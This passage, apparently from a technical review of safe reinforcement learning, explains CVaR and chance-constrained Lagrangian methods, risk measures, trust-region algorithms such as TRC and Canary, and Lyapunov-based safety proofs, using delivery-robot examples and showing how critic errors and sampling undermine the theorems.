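With the café robot's 100 trips and ν = 10, exactly 5% of trips exceed ν, so ν does not change. The estimated CVaR is 40, so λ rises by 35 times its step size. In the policy update, each of the four trips that cost 20 receives a penalty of 200λ, the café trip receives 2,200λ and the other 95 receive none. The café trip therefore accounts for 73% of the total penalty, and a batch without it gives a very different update.

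The version for a chance constraint does not need ν. Every trip at or above the limit gets the same penalty λ, whether it cost 20 or 120.

### What converges, and to what

The convergence proof depends on the three step sizes shrinking at different rates. In round k they could be k^−0.6 for ν, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for λ. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so the parameters can travel as far as they need to, while the sum of squares is finite, so the sampling noise eventually averages out. The ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one tends to zero. When the policy moves, ν has in effect already settled and λ has hardly changed. Chow and colleagues can then analyse one variable at a time. They treat the updates as a noisy version of a continuous flow and use the Lagrangian to build a Lyapunov function that decreases along it. (This function concerns the algorithm's parameters,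 not the robot's state.)

Their theorem states that the policy converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem. A policy is locally optimal if no small change to its parameters would improve it without exceeding the limit, although a very different policy might do better. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed maximum episode length under every policy, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. The algorithm also keeps all parameters within bounded ranges. A matching theorem covers chance constraints. Neither theorem limits the cost of the policies the robot runs during training.

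Chow and colleagues also developed actor-critic versions, which update the policy after every step instead of waiting for complete trips. The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and s, and it learns on a fourth, faster timescale. One version estimates the effect of ν by comparing the critic's predictions at values slightly above and below ν, and the other updates ν only when a trip ends.

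These versions need stronger assumptions. Chow and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the best fit its features allow, but their theorem about the policy assumes that the remaining error shrinks to zero, so it does not apply if the features can't represent the true values. The theorem for the CVaR version also assumes that training states come from the discounted visit distribution, which differs from running the policy and recording what happens. They leave a proof for the simpler procedure to future work.

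The multiplier λ may also fail to settle. The algorithm caps λ and doubles the cap whenever λ reaches it, but the proof that the final policy is feasible assumes that λ settles below the cap. Suppose the robot starts by taking the shortcut on half of its trips, under a CVaR limit of 5. The worst 5% of trips then all cost 8, so ν settles at 8 and no trip exceeds it. The penalty in the policy update is therefore zero, and the robot learns from reward alone to take the shortcut more often. CVaR stays at 8, so λ keeps rising, but this has no effect because λ multiplies the excess over ν, which is zero. Taking the shortcut slightly less often wouldn't lower CVaR, because the worst 5% of trips would still all be shortcuts.

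An experiment on when to buy goods whose price rises and falls at random shows a milder problem with local optima. The average cost of the worst 5% of runs was limited to 3. Without the limit, the policy-gradient method had an average cost of 1.18 overall and 4.46 in the worst 5% of runs. With it, both averages were 2.00, so the method met the limit but paid more than necessary. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.00 and 3 to local optimality. The actor-critic version, whose policy could also see the accumulated cost, met the same limit with an average cost of 1.34. A chance constraint limits how often costs exceed 3 but not by how much. The actor-critic method with this constraint met it, with a value at risk of 2.30, but its worst 5% of runs still had an average cost of 4.01.

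### Static risk, dynamic risk and a flawed shortcut

All of these limits are static, because they apply one risk measure at the start of a trip to its total cost. Partway through, a different plan can have the lowest risk under the same measure. Suppose that 5% of trips lead through a crowded market and the rest cost nothing. In the market, the robot can take a slow lane, which always costs 20, or cut through the stalls, which costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At the start, the worst 5% of trips are exactly the market trips. Their average cost is 20 in the slow lane and 10 through the stalls, so the stalls have the lower CVaR. Once the robot is in the market, the worst 5% of the remaining outcomes cost 20 in the slow lane and 100 through the stalls, so the slow lane has the lower CVaR.

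A time-consistent risk measure avoids this reversal. If it ranks one plan at least as high as another in every situation that can arise later, it also ranks that plan at least as high now. Dynamic risk measures achieve this by applying a static measure at each step, working backwards from the end. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops the theory for costs with no upper limit, and cites a result that only measures built this way are time-consistent.

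The repeated measure is harder to interpret. In the market example, applying the 5% CVaR twice gives the stalls a value of 100, because it averages only the worst 5% of outcomes within the worst 5% of trips, or 0.25% of all trips. With more steps, the value approaches the worst case. A designer who wants the average cost of the worst 5% of trips to stay below 5 therefore needs the static version, even though it is harder to compute.

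One popular way to compute static CVaR changes the tail fraction as the task proceeds. Every market trip belongs to the worst 5%, so once the robot is in the market it should compare plain averages, which means using a tail fraction of 100%. In another 2015 paper, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone added the current tail fraction to the state and solved the problem step by step. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than accumulated cost. Many later papers adopted the method.

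Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail however fine the grid. In their counterexample, an agent tries to maximise the average reward over the worst half of outcomes. It starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In the second, it always receives 10. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes are all zeros and average 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains the losses and some of the 10s, and averages −14. The best achievable value is 0, but the step-by-step method returns 4.

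For a fixed policy, the correct calculation imagines an opponent who decides how much of the worst half comes from each starting state. The error arises because the step-by-step method lets the agent pick its action after seeing that decision. If the opponent puts all the weight on the first state, the agent gambles and gets 40, and if the opponent puts 40% there, the agent plays safe and gets 6. Reacting in this way always gets the agent at least 4, but a real agent must commit to a policy before the opponent decides.

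Hau and colleagues showed that the decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which may explain why earlier researchers missed the problem. They also gave a corrected decomposition for value at risk that does find the best policy. The problem does not affect methods that add accumulated cost to the state, including the Lagrangian method above. The flawed method had already been used in motion planning for automated vehicles.

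### Entropic risk and variance

Two older measures avoid choosing a tail fraction. Entropic risk replaces the average cost with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big],$$

where a larger β gives more weight to expensive trips. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for undiscounted costs this measure splits exactly into steps and is time-consistent. The difficulty is choosing β. For the café robot, entropic risk is about 3.2 at β = 0.01 and 74 at β = 0.1, and neither number has a direct meaning for someone deciding how much harm is acceptable.

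Variance is easier to estimate but penalises improvements as well as disasters. If a robot's cost is 5 on every trip and then falls to 0 on half of them, the variance rises from 0 to 6.25 even though no trip has become worse. Variance is still useful alongside the mean because together they limit the probability of very large costs.

### Trust regions with a Gaussian tail

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adapts CPO's trust-region update to a CVaR limit. It trains one critic for future cost and another for its square, which together give the mean μ and standard deviation σ of total cost. It assumes that total cost is Gaussian, so for a 5% tail, CVaR = μ + 2.06σ. The café robot has μ = 2 and σ = 12.5, so the formula gives 27.8, but the true CVaR is 40.

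Kim and Oh proved an upper bound on the CVaR of the next policy. The bound is a prediction from the current policy's data plus an error term that grows with the largest difference between the two policies in any state. Like CPO, their algorithm drops the error term and relies on a trust region instead. But the trust region limits only the average difference over the states the robot visits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the update the algorithm makes, even if the costs are Gaussian.

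In simulated navigation with three types of robot, TRC kept its CVaR between 0.016 and 0.019 per step, under a limit of 0.025. Kim and Oh calculated these figures with the same Gaussian formula, so they don't test the Gaussian assumption. They then ran the trained policy on a wheeled Jackal robot without further training. The robot hit no obstacles in 10 trips, while with CPO it hit one in 4 of 10. Ten trips without a collision are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 26%.

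*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives some evidence that the Gaussian assumption can greatly underestimate risk. In two of its simulated tasks, the chance of exceeding the cost limit would be roughly one in a billion and one in ten million if costs followed a Gaussian with the measured mean and variance. The actual rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

### Trust regions without an assumed distribution

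The method in that paper, Canary, enforces a chance constraint with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If μ is below the limit d, then

$$P(C > d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α is the same as requiring μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d. For a 5% tail, the multiplier on σ is 4.36, about twice the Gaussian value, and the left-hand side for the café robot is 56.4. With d = 5, the robot fails this Cantelli constraint by a wide margin, though it narrowly satisfies the chance constraint. The left-hand side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance could have, so a policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit and the chance constraint.

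CPO can handle only quantities that add up over steps, and the square of the total cost is not obviously such a quantity. Canary turns it into one by giving each step a cost of c² + 2yc (without discounting), where c is the step's original cost and y is the original cost accumulated before it. Three steps with an original cost of 1 each get new costs of 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the square of 3. The policy and critics need y as an input, so this method also adds accumulated cost to the state.

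The bound for one update concerns the quantity B = (1/α − 1)σ² − (d − μ)², which must be at most 0. Let μ_k be the current policy's average cost. Let A₁ and A₂ be the largest average advantages of the new policy in any state, ignoring the sign, for the cost and for the squared cost. Then the new policy satisfies

$$B \le \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)A_2 + 2dA_1 + \frac{2A_1}{\alpha}\Big(\mu_k + \frac{A_1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\right].$$

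The factor in front comes from CPO's bound, and dividing by α weakens the result for stricter limits. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, α = 0.02, A₁ = 0.1 and μ_k = 2, the last term alone allows B to reach 168,000. For comparison, (d − μ)² is 9 for the café robot. A positive B also gives no limit on the probability of an expensive trip, and according to the paper itself, none of its updates guarantees the chance constraint.

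The bound leaves out estimation error, which matters more here than in CPO because at α = 0.02 an error of 1 in the mean squared cost changes B by 49. Canary has an advantage when most trips have some cost, because it uses all of them to estimate the mean and variance, while a direct CVaR estimate relies on the few worst trips. This advantage disappears for the café robot, because 95 of its 100 trips have zero cost.

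The paper tested Canary with a limit of 2% on the share of episodes that are costly, using 30 training runs per task. The table compares it with CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method that constrains CVaR directly. The violation rate is the average over the second half of training, and a run counts as safe if its own average is at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
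| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation around hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable as CVaR-CPO on every task but earned roughly 30–40% less reward. The theorem does not explain this reliability, because the experiments did not discount costs and the bound is infinite at γ = 1. In the first two tasks, every run also settled at a policy that broke the Cantelli constraint, with B above 0. Most of these policies still met the 2% limit because Cantelli's inequality allows for much heavier tails than these tasks produced. This margin would be smaller in a task with a heavier tail.

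## Proofs that use Lyapunov functions

Control engineers can often prove that a system will settle down without predicting its path. For example, a ball rolling across a level floor keeps losing energy to friction, so it must eventually stop, even if we don't know where. The ball's energy is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function of the system's state that is required to decrease from step to step. This decrease proves a property of the whole trajectory. The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in the late 19th century.

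Safe reinforcement learning uses Lyapunov functions for two purposes. The first is to show stability, meaning that the system reaches a target state and stays near it. If the delivery robot starts 4 metres from its charging dock and every step brings it at least 0.2 metres closer, it will arrive within 20 steps, but it may still hit someone on the way. The second purpose is to keep the total cost of an episode within a budget. Here the Lyapunov function is an upper limit on the cost still to come, and it must fall on average by at least the cost of each step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) explains that in control theory, Lyapunov functions usually certify stability, while barrier functions certify that a system respects its constraints. Using a Lyapunov function to enforce a cost budget departs from this convention.

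### Reaching a target whatever the agent does

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) restricted a learning agent to actions that decrease a Lyapunov function. Let L be positive everywhere outside the target. If every available action either reaches the target or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, the system reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is taken at the starting state. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below while the system was still outside the target, which contradicts L being positive there. The fixed amount matters because a quantity that goes from 1.5 to 1.25 to 1.125 and so on falls at every step but never gets below 1.

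The theorem holds however the agent chooses among its actions, so it covers agents that are still learning, explore at random or have learned a bad policy.

A second theorem covers systems with random disturbances, where no action is certain to lower L. It requires an upper limit on L and, at each step, some minimum probability that L falls by a sufficient amount. The system then eventually reaches the target with probability one, because a long enough run of such falls must happen at some point, but the wait can be long. If ten falls in a row are needed and each has a probability of 0.5, the proof still allows a 37% chance that the system has not reached the target after 10,240 steps.

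Perkins and Barto tested the first theorem on a simulated pendulum that starts hanging down and has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to gain energy. In their units, the energy is 0 at the start and 2 when the pendulum stands still at the top, and L is 2 minus the energy. They designed two controllers that push in the direction of the swing, one at full strength and one at half strength. Each raises the energy by at least a fixed amount per second. The agent learned when to use each controller. The table compares this agent with agents that had other actions available, over 25 training runs each.

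| Available actions | First 10 test trials that reached the target | Average time in the last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 21.0 s | 35 s |
| The same two, plus constant pushes | 96% | 19.8 s | Stopped at 900 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50% | 18.7 s | Stopped at 900 s |

The second row shows that offering the agent safe actions isn't enough if it can also choose others. The restriction also left the first agent the slowest. A push adds little energy while the pendulum is moving slowly, so the fastest strategy sometimes pushes against the swing to turn the pendulum around sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, which violates the theorem's condition. A simulated robot arm with three joints gave a similar result. The restricted agent's final average cost was 320, compared with 284 for the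 unrestricted one, but its worst test trial had a cost of about 2,400, compared with about 245,000 for the unrestricted agent's worst.

These guarantees depend on known equations of motion and on a Lyapunov function that an engineer already has. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that with known equations, the agent could do all its learning in simulation, where safety during learning is not an issue.

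### Learning the dynamics without leaving a safe region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) partly removed this limitation in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their agent starts with a rough model of the system and learns the rest from measurements. To be safe, it must stay inside a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to return to its target. For a pendulum with a weak motor, this region excludes angles from which the pendulum would inevitably fall.

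Let v be a Lyapunov function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The states where v is at most some level c form a region of attraction if one step of the policy lowers v from each of them except the target. The system can't leave this region, because v would have to rise above c. The decrease in v doesn't need a fixed minimum size, because the system's motion and v are continuous, so the decrease can approach zero only as the state approaches the target.

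The agent does not know exactly where a step will lead, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. The proof assumes that, with high probability, the true result lies within the margin for all states and actions at once. The agent then requires the highest value that the Lyapunov function v could take within that margin after the step to be below its current value.

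No computer can check infinitely many states one by one. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid instead and assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the state or action causes only a proportionally small change in the result. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, it is enough that v falls at each grid point by more than

$$\big(L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v\big)\,\tau,$$

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the steepest slopes of v, of the system's motion and of the policy. With slopes of 1, 1 and 2 and a τ of 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.04 at each grid point. Very close to the target, v is itself below 0.04 and no point can pass. The method therefore starts from a policy that is already known to be safe in a small region around the target.

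To expand this region, the agent looks for actions whose highest plausible result still lies inside it. Among those, it tries the one whose result is most uncertain, adds the measurement to its model and computes a new policy and region. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this exploration never leaves the true region of attraction. They also proved that after finitely many measurements the agent has explored at least as much as one that knew, to within a small error, how every step in its safe region changes v. The exploration guarantee requires stronger smoothness assumptions and a generally intractable optimisation, so the version they ran keeps only the safety argument.

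In a simulation, this version trained a small neural network to balance a pendulum. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. To learn faster, the experiment used a narrower margin of error than the theorem requires. This margin holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. If it had a 1% chance of being wrong at each point in a grid of 10,000, it would be wrong at 100 points on average.

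The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 points. The three-joint arm has six variables and would need a trillion points.

### From a cost budget to a test at each state

Neither of these methods limits a cost that accumulates over an episode. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) adapted Lyapunov functions to do this in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a CMDP with finitely many states, an undiscounted cost c(s) that depends on the state, and episodes that end after at most H steps.

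The Bellman operator takes any function L of the state and computes the cost of the current step plus the average of L at the next state:

$$T_\pi[L](s) = c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,L(s').$$

The method starts from a baseline policy π_B that is already known to be feasible. A non-negative function L is a Lyapunov function for this baseline and a budget d if it meets three conditions:

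- At every state before the end of the episode, T_{π_B}[L](s) ≤ L(s).
- At the end of the episode, L is 0.
- At the starting state s₀, L(s₀) ≤ d.

Any other policy π must then satisfy the first condition itself, with T_π[L](s) ≤ L(s) at every state. This test is local because checking a state requires only the policy's action probabilities there and the values of L one step ahead.

The proof that passing is sufficient applies the test again and again. At the start, L(s₀) is at least the first step's cost plus the average of L at the next state. The same is true at the next state, so the right-hand side can replace L there, and so on:

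$$L(s_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_0) + L(s_1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_0) + c(s_1) + L(s_2)\big] \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t)\Big].$$

After H steps every episode has ended and L is 0, so only the costs remain. The average total cost of π is therefore at most L(s₀), which is at most d. The same argument works from any starting state s, so L(s) is an upper limit on the average remaining cost from s.

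Unlike CPO's bound, the Lyapunov bound has no error term that grows with the horizon, because the test applies at every state, however often the new policy visits it. But it requires correct values of L everywhere, including in states the robot has hardly ever visited.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost, so rare trips can still have very high costs. L also depends only on where the robot is, not on how much of the budget it has already spent. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state. Subtracting each step's actual cost from the budget works if the environment and policy are deterministic, but it does not guarantee safety when they involve chance. The paper therefore proposes a softer update, which guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit but may exclude some feasible policies.

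### How the baseline leaves room for improvement

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's expected future cost. It meets the first condition with equality, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A new policy could take an action that raises the expected cost only if it offset this with a less costly action in the same state.

Chow and colleagues create room by adding an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to the real cost at each state. The Lyapunov function is the baseline's average total of both:

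$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t \big(c(s_t) + \varepsilon(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The local test counts only the real cost, so the baseline now passes with ε(s) to spare, and a new policy can use this margin. Let Q(s,a) be the real cost at s plus the average of L after action a. The test becomes

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon(s).$$

Switching from the baseline to the new policy for one step may raise the expected value by at most ε(s). This condition is linear in the new policy's action probabilities, so a small linear program in each state can find the best probabilities that satisfy it.

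The auxiliary costs must fit within the budget. If N(s) is the average number of times the baseline visits state s in an episode, the limit L(s₀) ≤ d becomes

$$\sum_s N(s)\,\varepsilon(s) \le d - J_c(\pi_B),$$

where J_c(π_B) is the baseline's average cost. If ε is the same in every state, its largest possible value is the unused budget divided by the average length of an episode.

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline always takes the detour, which has an average cost of 2 and lasts 30 steps on average. A budget of 5 leaves 3 units unused, so each step may add ε = 3/30 = 0.1 units of cost. At the depot, L is 2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the budget. Halfway along, with 15 steps and an average cost of 1 still to come, L is 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5.

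Suppose that at this halfway point the robot can cut across a flower bed, which adds 1 to the expected cost and saves no time. It may do so with probability at most 0.1, because 0.1 × 1 uses up the whole margin. If the cut instead saves nine steps, the robot may always take it. L includes 0.1 for each remaining step, so saving nine steps lowers it by 0.9, and the net increase of 0.1 equals the margin. Three such cuts would add 3 to the cost and save 27 of the 30 steps, so the total remains within the budget.

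Driving carelessly in an alley, which adds a cost of 10 each time, would be allowed on at most 1% of visits, even if the baseline almost never enters the alley.

### Where to put the unused budget

Spreading the unused budget evenly can be very restrictive. Suppose the robot's only real decision is whether to take the detour or the shortcut at the depot. The shortcut takes 20 steps and has an average cost of 8. The best feasible policy takes it on half of all trips. The table shows what the local test allows for three ways of placing the 3 unused units.

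| Placement of the auxiliary cost | L after choosing the detour | L after choosing the shortcut | Largest permitted share of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | 4.9 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 3 at the depot | 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 300 in a side street that the robot enters on 1% of detours | 5 | 8 | 0% |

In each case L at the depot is 5, and the average of L after the decision must not exceed 5. An even spread reserves almost all of the margin for later steps where the robot has nothing to decide. Putting the whole margin at the depot gives the best policy immediately, but a designer would have to know in advance where the important decision is.

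Chow and colleagues choose ε with a linear program that maximises the sum of ε(s) over all states, since larger auxiliary costs admit more policies. With only one limit on the total, the solution puts all the auxiliary cost in the state that the baseline visits least, because each unit there uses the least budget. This can produce the bottom row of the table, where a huge margin in a rarely used side street leaves the robot no freedom at the depot. If the baseline never visits some state, auxiliary cost there uses no budget, so the program has no finite solution. The even spread avoids both problems, and Chow and colleagues use it in their neural-network algorithms.

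### Safe policy iteration

A restrictive test matters less if the algorithm can repeat it. In safe policy iteration, the policy from one round becomes the baseline for the next. Each round has two steps:

- Compute the current policy's average cost and visits, choose ε, and calculate L.
- Compute the current policy's future reward from each state. In every state, choose the action probabilities that promise the most reward among those that pass the local test.

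Chow and colleagues proved that if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too. The current policy always satisfies the Lyapunov constraint built from it, so each round has at least one solution, and any solution keeps the average cost within the budget. They also proved that the average reward from any state never falls between rounds. Using the new policy for one step and then the old one is at least as good as using the old one throughout, and repeating this argument extends the result to the whole episode. If small terms are added to make each round's solution unique, the sequence of policies converges.

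In the two-route example with the even spread, the robot takes the shortcut on 2% of trips after the first round and 3.9% after the second. Each round closes 4% of the remaining gap to the best share, 50%. After 50 rounds the robot takes the shortcut on 43.5% of trips, with an average cost of 4.6 and an average reward of 8.3, close to the maximum of 8.5. Progress is slower than with the Lagrangian method, but none of these policies exceeds the budget.

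It can also settle on a policy that is not the best. Suppose the robot passes two corners on every trip and can cut across a flower bed at either one, at a cost of 3 each time. Cutting the first corner earns an extra reward of 1 and cutting the second earns 3. With 3 units of the budget unused, the best policy always cuts only the second corner, for a gain of 3. But the even spread gives both corners the same margin in every round, so the probabilities of cutting them rise together until each approaches 50% and the budget runs out, for a gain of only 2. The margin is then zero, so the test at the second corner forbids cutting it more often, even if the robot cuts the first less often.

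The requirement for a feasible first policy can also be a problem. Chow and colleagues suggest starting with the policy that minimises cost and ignores reward. Finding it is ordinary reinforcement learning when the transition probabilities are known, but a robot that has to learn it by trial and error may cause harm. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), which compares another method with the Lyapunov approach, started its experiments from a random policy. Whenever the policy was infeasible, the update ignored reward and only reduced cost, as in CPO's recovery step. The proof that every policy is feasible does not cover these updates, because it requires the first policy to be feasible.

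### What a guarantee of the best policy requires

Chow and colleagues also asked when the local test admits the best feasible policy π\*. They first showed that a perfect auxiliary cost always exists, in the sense that it makes L equal to the average future cost of π\*. Calculating it requires knowing π\*, so they replaced it with an upper limit that depends only on how much π\* and the baseline differ. This larger auxiliary cost must still fit within the budget, and π\* must still pass the resulting test. Their Assumption 1 ensures both. Rearranged, it requires that at every state

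$$D_{TV}(\pi^*\|\pi_B)[s] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2H}\,\min\left\{\frac{d - J_c(\pi_B)}{H\,c_{\max}},\; \frac{H\,c_{\max} - \bar{D}}{H\,c_{\max} + \bar{D}}\right\}.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, c_max is the largest cost of a single step, and D̄ is the highest average cost any policy could incur from any state. If the assumption holds, standard dynamic programming with the local test finds the best feasible policy.

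The condition is very strict. Even if no trip lasts longer than 30 steps, the first term in the braces limits the distance to 3/(2 × 30²), or about 0.0017. At the depot, the coin toss between shortcut and detour is 0.5 from the baseline, 300 times the limit. The second term can be stricter still. If some policy could keep the robot in a flower bed for an entire trip of maximum length, D̄ would equal H × c_max and the limit would be zero, so the condition would hold only if the baseline were already the best policy.

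Chow and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 1 is also difficult to check, because doing so requires a good estimate of the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and on the two routes safe policy iteration approaches the best policy without it. For the general case, they claim only that the algorithm often comes close to the best policy in practice, not that it is optimal. Feasibility does not depend on the assumption.

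### A planning test with a known model

Chow and colleagues tested how close it comes on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent had to travel from one corner to a target on the opposite side in as few moves as possible. Each step on an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the budget was 5. Each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. Obstacles covered from 0 to 50% of the squares, and the results are averages over 20 trials. Every algorithm knew the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest cost.

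Safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good rewards at all obstacle densities. Safe value iteration, a related algorithm, also found feasible policies at every density, but their rewards fell as the density rose. The Lagrangian solutions were close to the best in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

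They also tested two older methods that replace the budget with stricter conditions that are easier to check. One limits the expected cost of every step to the budget divided by the maximum episode length, here 5/200 = 0.025. Unlike the Lyapunov test, this limit doesn't allow for places where even the safest policy has a higher cost, or let budget left over from easy stretches be used in hard ones. Both methods produced feasible policies that were hardly better than the starting policy.

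Because the model was known, this test met the main conditions of the feasibility proof, so the feasible results mostly confirm that the program worked as intended. The good rewards are more informative because no theorem guaranteed them. For a budget of 5 and a maximum length of 200 steps, Assumption 1 would require the starting policy to be within 0.00007 of the best policy at every state, which is very unlikely for a policy that ignores the number of moves.

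When the model is known, the linear program over visit counts finds the best feasible policy exactly, so the test doesn't show that the Lyapunov method is necessary in that case. The Lyapunov method's advantage there is speed. On a larger grid of 60 by 60, the linear program took more than 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds, in roughly 60 rounds of 25 seconds each.

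The bigger potential advantage is that the local test has the same form as the updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, which can work without a model. But *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that there is one test for every state, and that with continuous actions each test involves an integral over all actions. A robot with a camera therefore needs neural networks to estimate L and enforce the test approximately. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of Lyapunov certificates under function approximation as an open problem.

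## How neural networks and sampling break the assumptions of the proofs

The proofs for average cost, for rare large costs and for Lyapunov functions describe algorithms that work with exact values and exact averages, which a program that trains a neural network doesn't have. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) explains that each policy update provably improves performance when a table stores every value, but that such guarantees become difficult to establish once function approximation replaces the table.

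The table lists the substitutions that turn a proved algorithm into a running one.

| The proof uses | The program uses | Methods most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact future costs | A critic's estimates | All |
| Data from the current policy | Stored data from earlier policies | Off-policy methods |
| A test at every state | One average over a batch | Lyapunov methods |
| The exact solution of each update | A linearised step, shortened if necessary | CPO and its relatives |
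| Averages over all possible episodes | A batch of sampled episodes | All, CVaR methods most |
| Step sizes that shrink at different rates | Constant step sizes | Lagrangian methods |

### How small errors in a critic add up

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline policy has a true average cost of 2, but the critic estimates it as 1. If the budget is 5, the Lyapunov method spreads 4 unused units over the trip instead of 3. The local tests keep the true cost below the baseline's true cost plus the units spread, which is 2 + 4 = 6, so the proof doesn't rule out a policy that exceeds the budget by up to 1.

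The permitted excess always equals the amount by which the critic underestimates the baseline's cost, so it grows from round to round only if that underestimate grows, for example because the new policy takes the robot to unfamiliar streets. If the error stays the same, so that the next policy's true cost is 6 and the critic estimates 5, no budget is left to spread.

Errors in the individual tests add up along the trip. Suppose they allow a policy π to pass even though it breaks the Lyapunov condition by up to η, so that at every state

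$$T_\pi[L](s) \le L(s) + \eta.$$

The original proof applies the condition at one state after another until the episode ends. Doing the same here adds η once per step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \;\le\; L(s_0) + \eta\,\bar N \;\le\; d + \eta\,\bar N,$$

where N̄ is the average number of steps in an episode under π. An η of 0.05 looks negligible, since it is a twentieth of one step on an obstacle. Over 30 steps it permits an excess of 1.5, and over 200 steps an excess of 10, which is twice the whole budget. The wrong baseline estimate is a case of the same formula, because an error of 1 spread over 30 steps gives an η of 1/30.

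Longer trips also allow less error in each test. Spreading 3 unused units over 30 steps gives each test a margin of 0.1, so an error of 0.05 is half the margin. Over 200 steps the margin is 0.015, and the same error is more than three times that.

η can come from the policy network as well as the critic. For problems with many states, Chow and colleagues used policy distillation, which trains a network to imitate the action probabilities from the local linear programs. If the network gives a probability of 0.01 to an action that the linear program ruled out, and that action raises the expected cost by 5, that alone makes η 0.05.

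Discounting replaces the number of steps with 1/(1 − γ), and this factor can appear twice in an error bound. The critic is trained to make its estimate at each state match the cost of the step plus the discounted estimate at the next state. The remaining mismatch is the Bellman residual. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns learning from a fixed dataset, bounds the critic's error by the largest residual divided by 1 − γ, and the policy's excess cost by 2/(1 − γ) times the critic's error. At γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 allows a critic error of 1 and an excess cost of 200. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

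### Why the errors lean towards danger

Even if a critic's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors don't cancel out, because the algorithm uses the estimates to choose actions. Suppose two actions have the same true future cost, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. If the algorithm chooses the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be too low unless both are too high, which happens one time in four. The chosen estimate is therefore 0.05 too low on average. With ten such actions, it is almost 0.1 too low on average.

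This bias can accumulate because critics usually bootstrap, meaning they learn from their own estimate at the next state. A shortfall of 0.05 at one state enters the training target for the state before it, where a new choice adds another 0.05. Over a 30-step trip, the total can reach 1.5.

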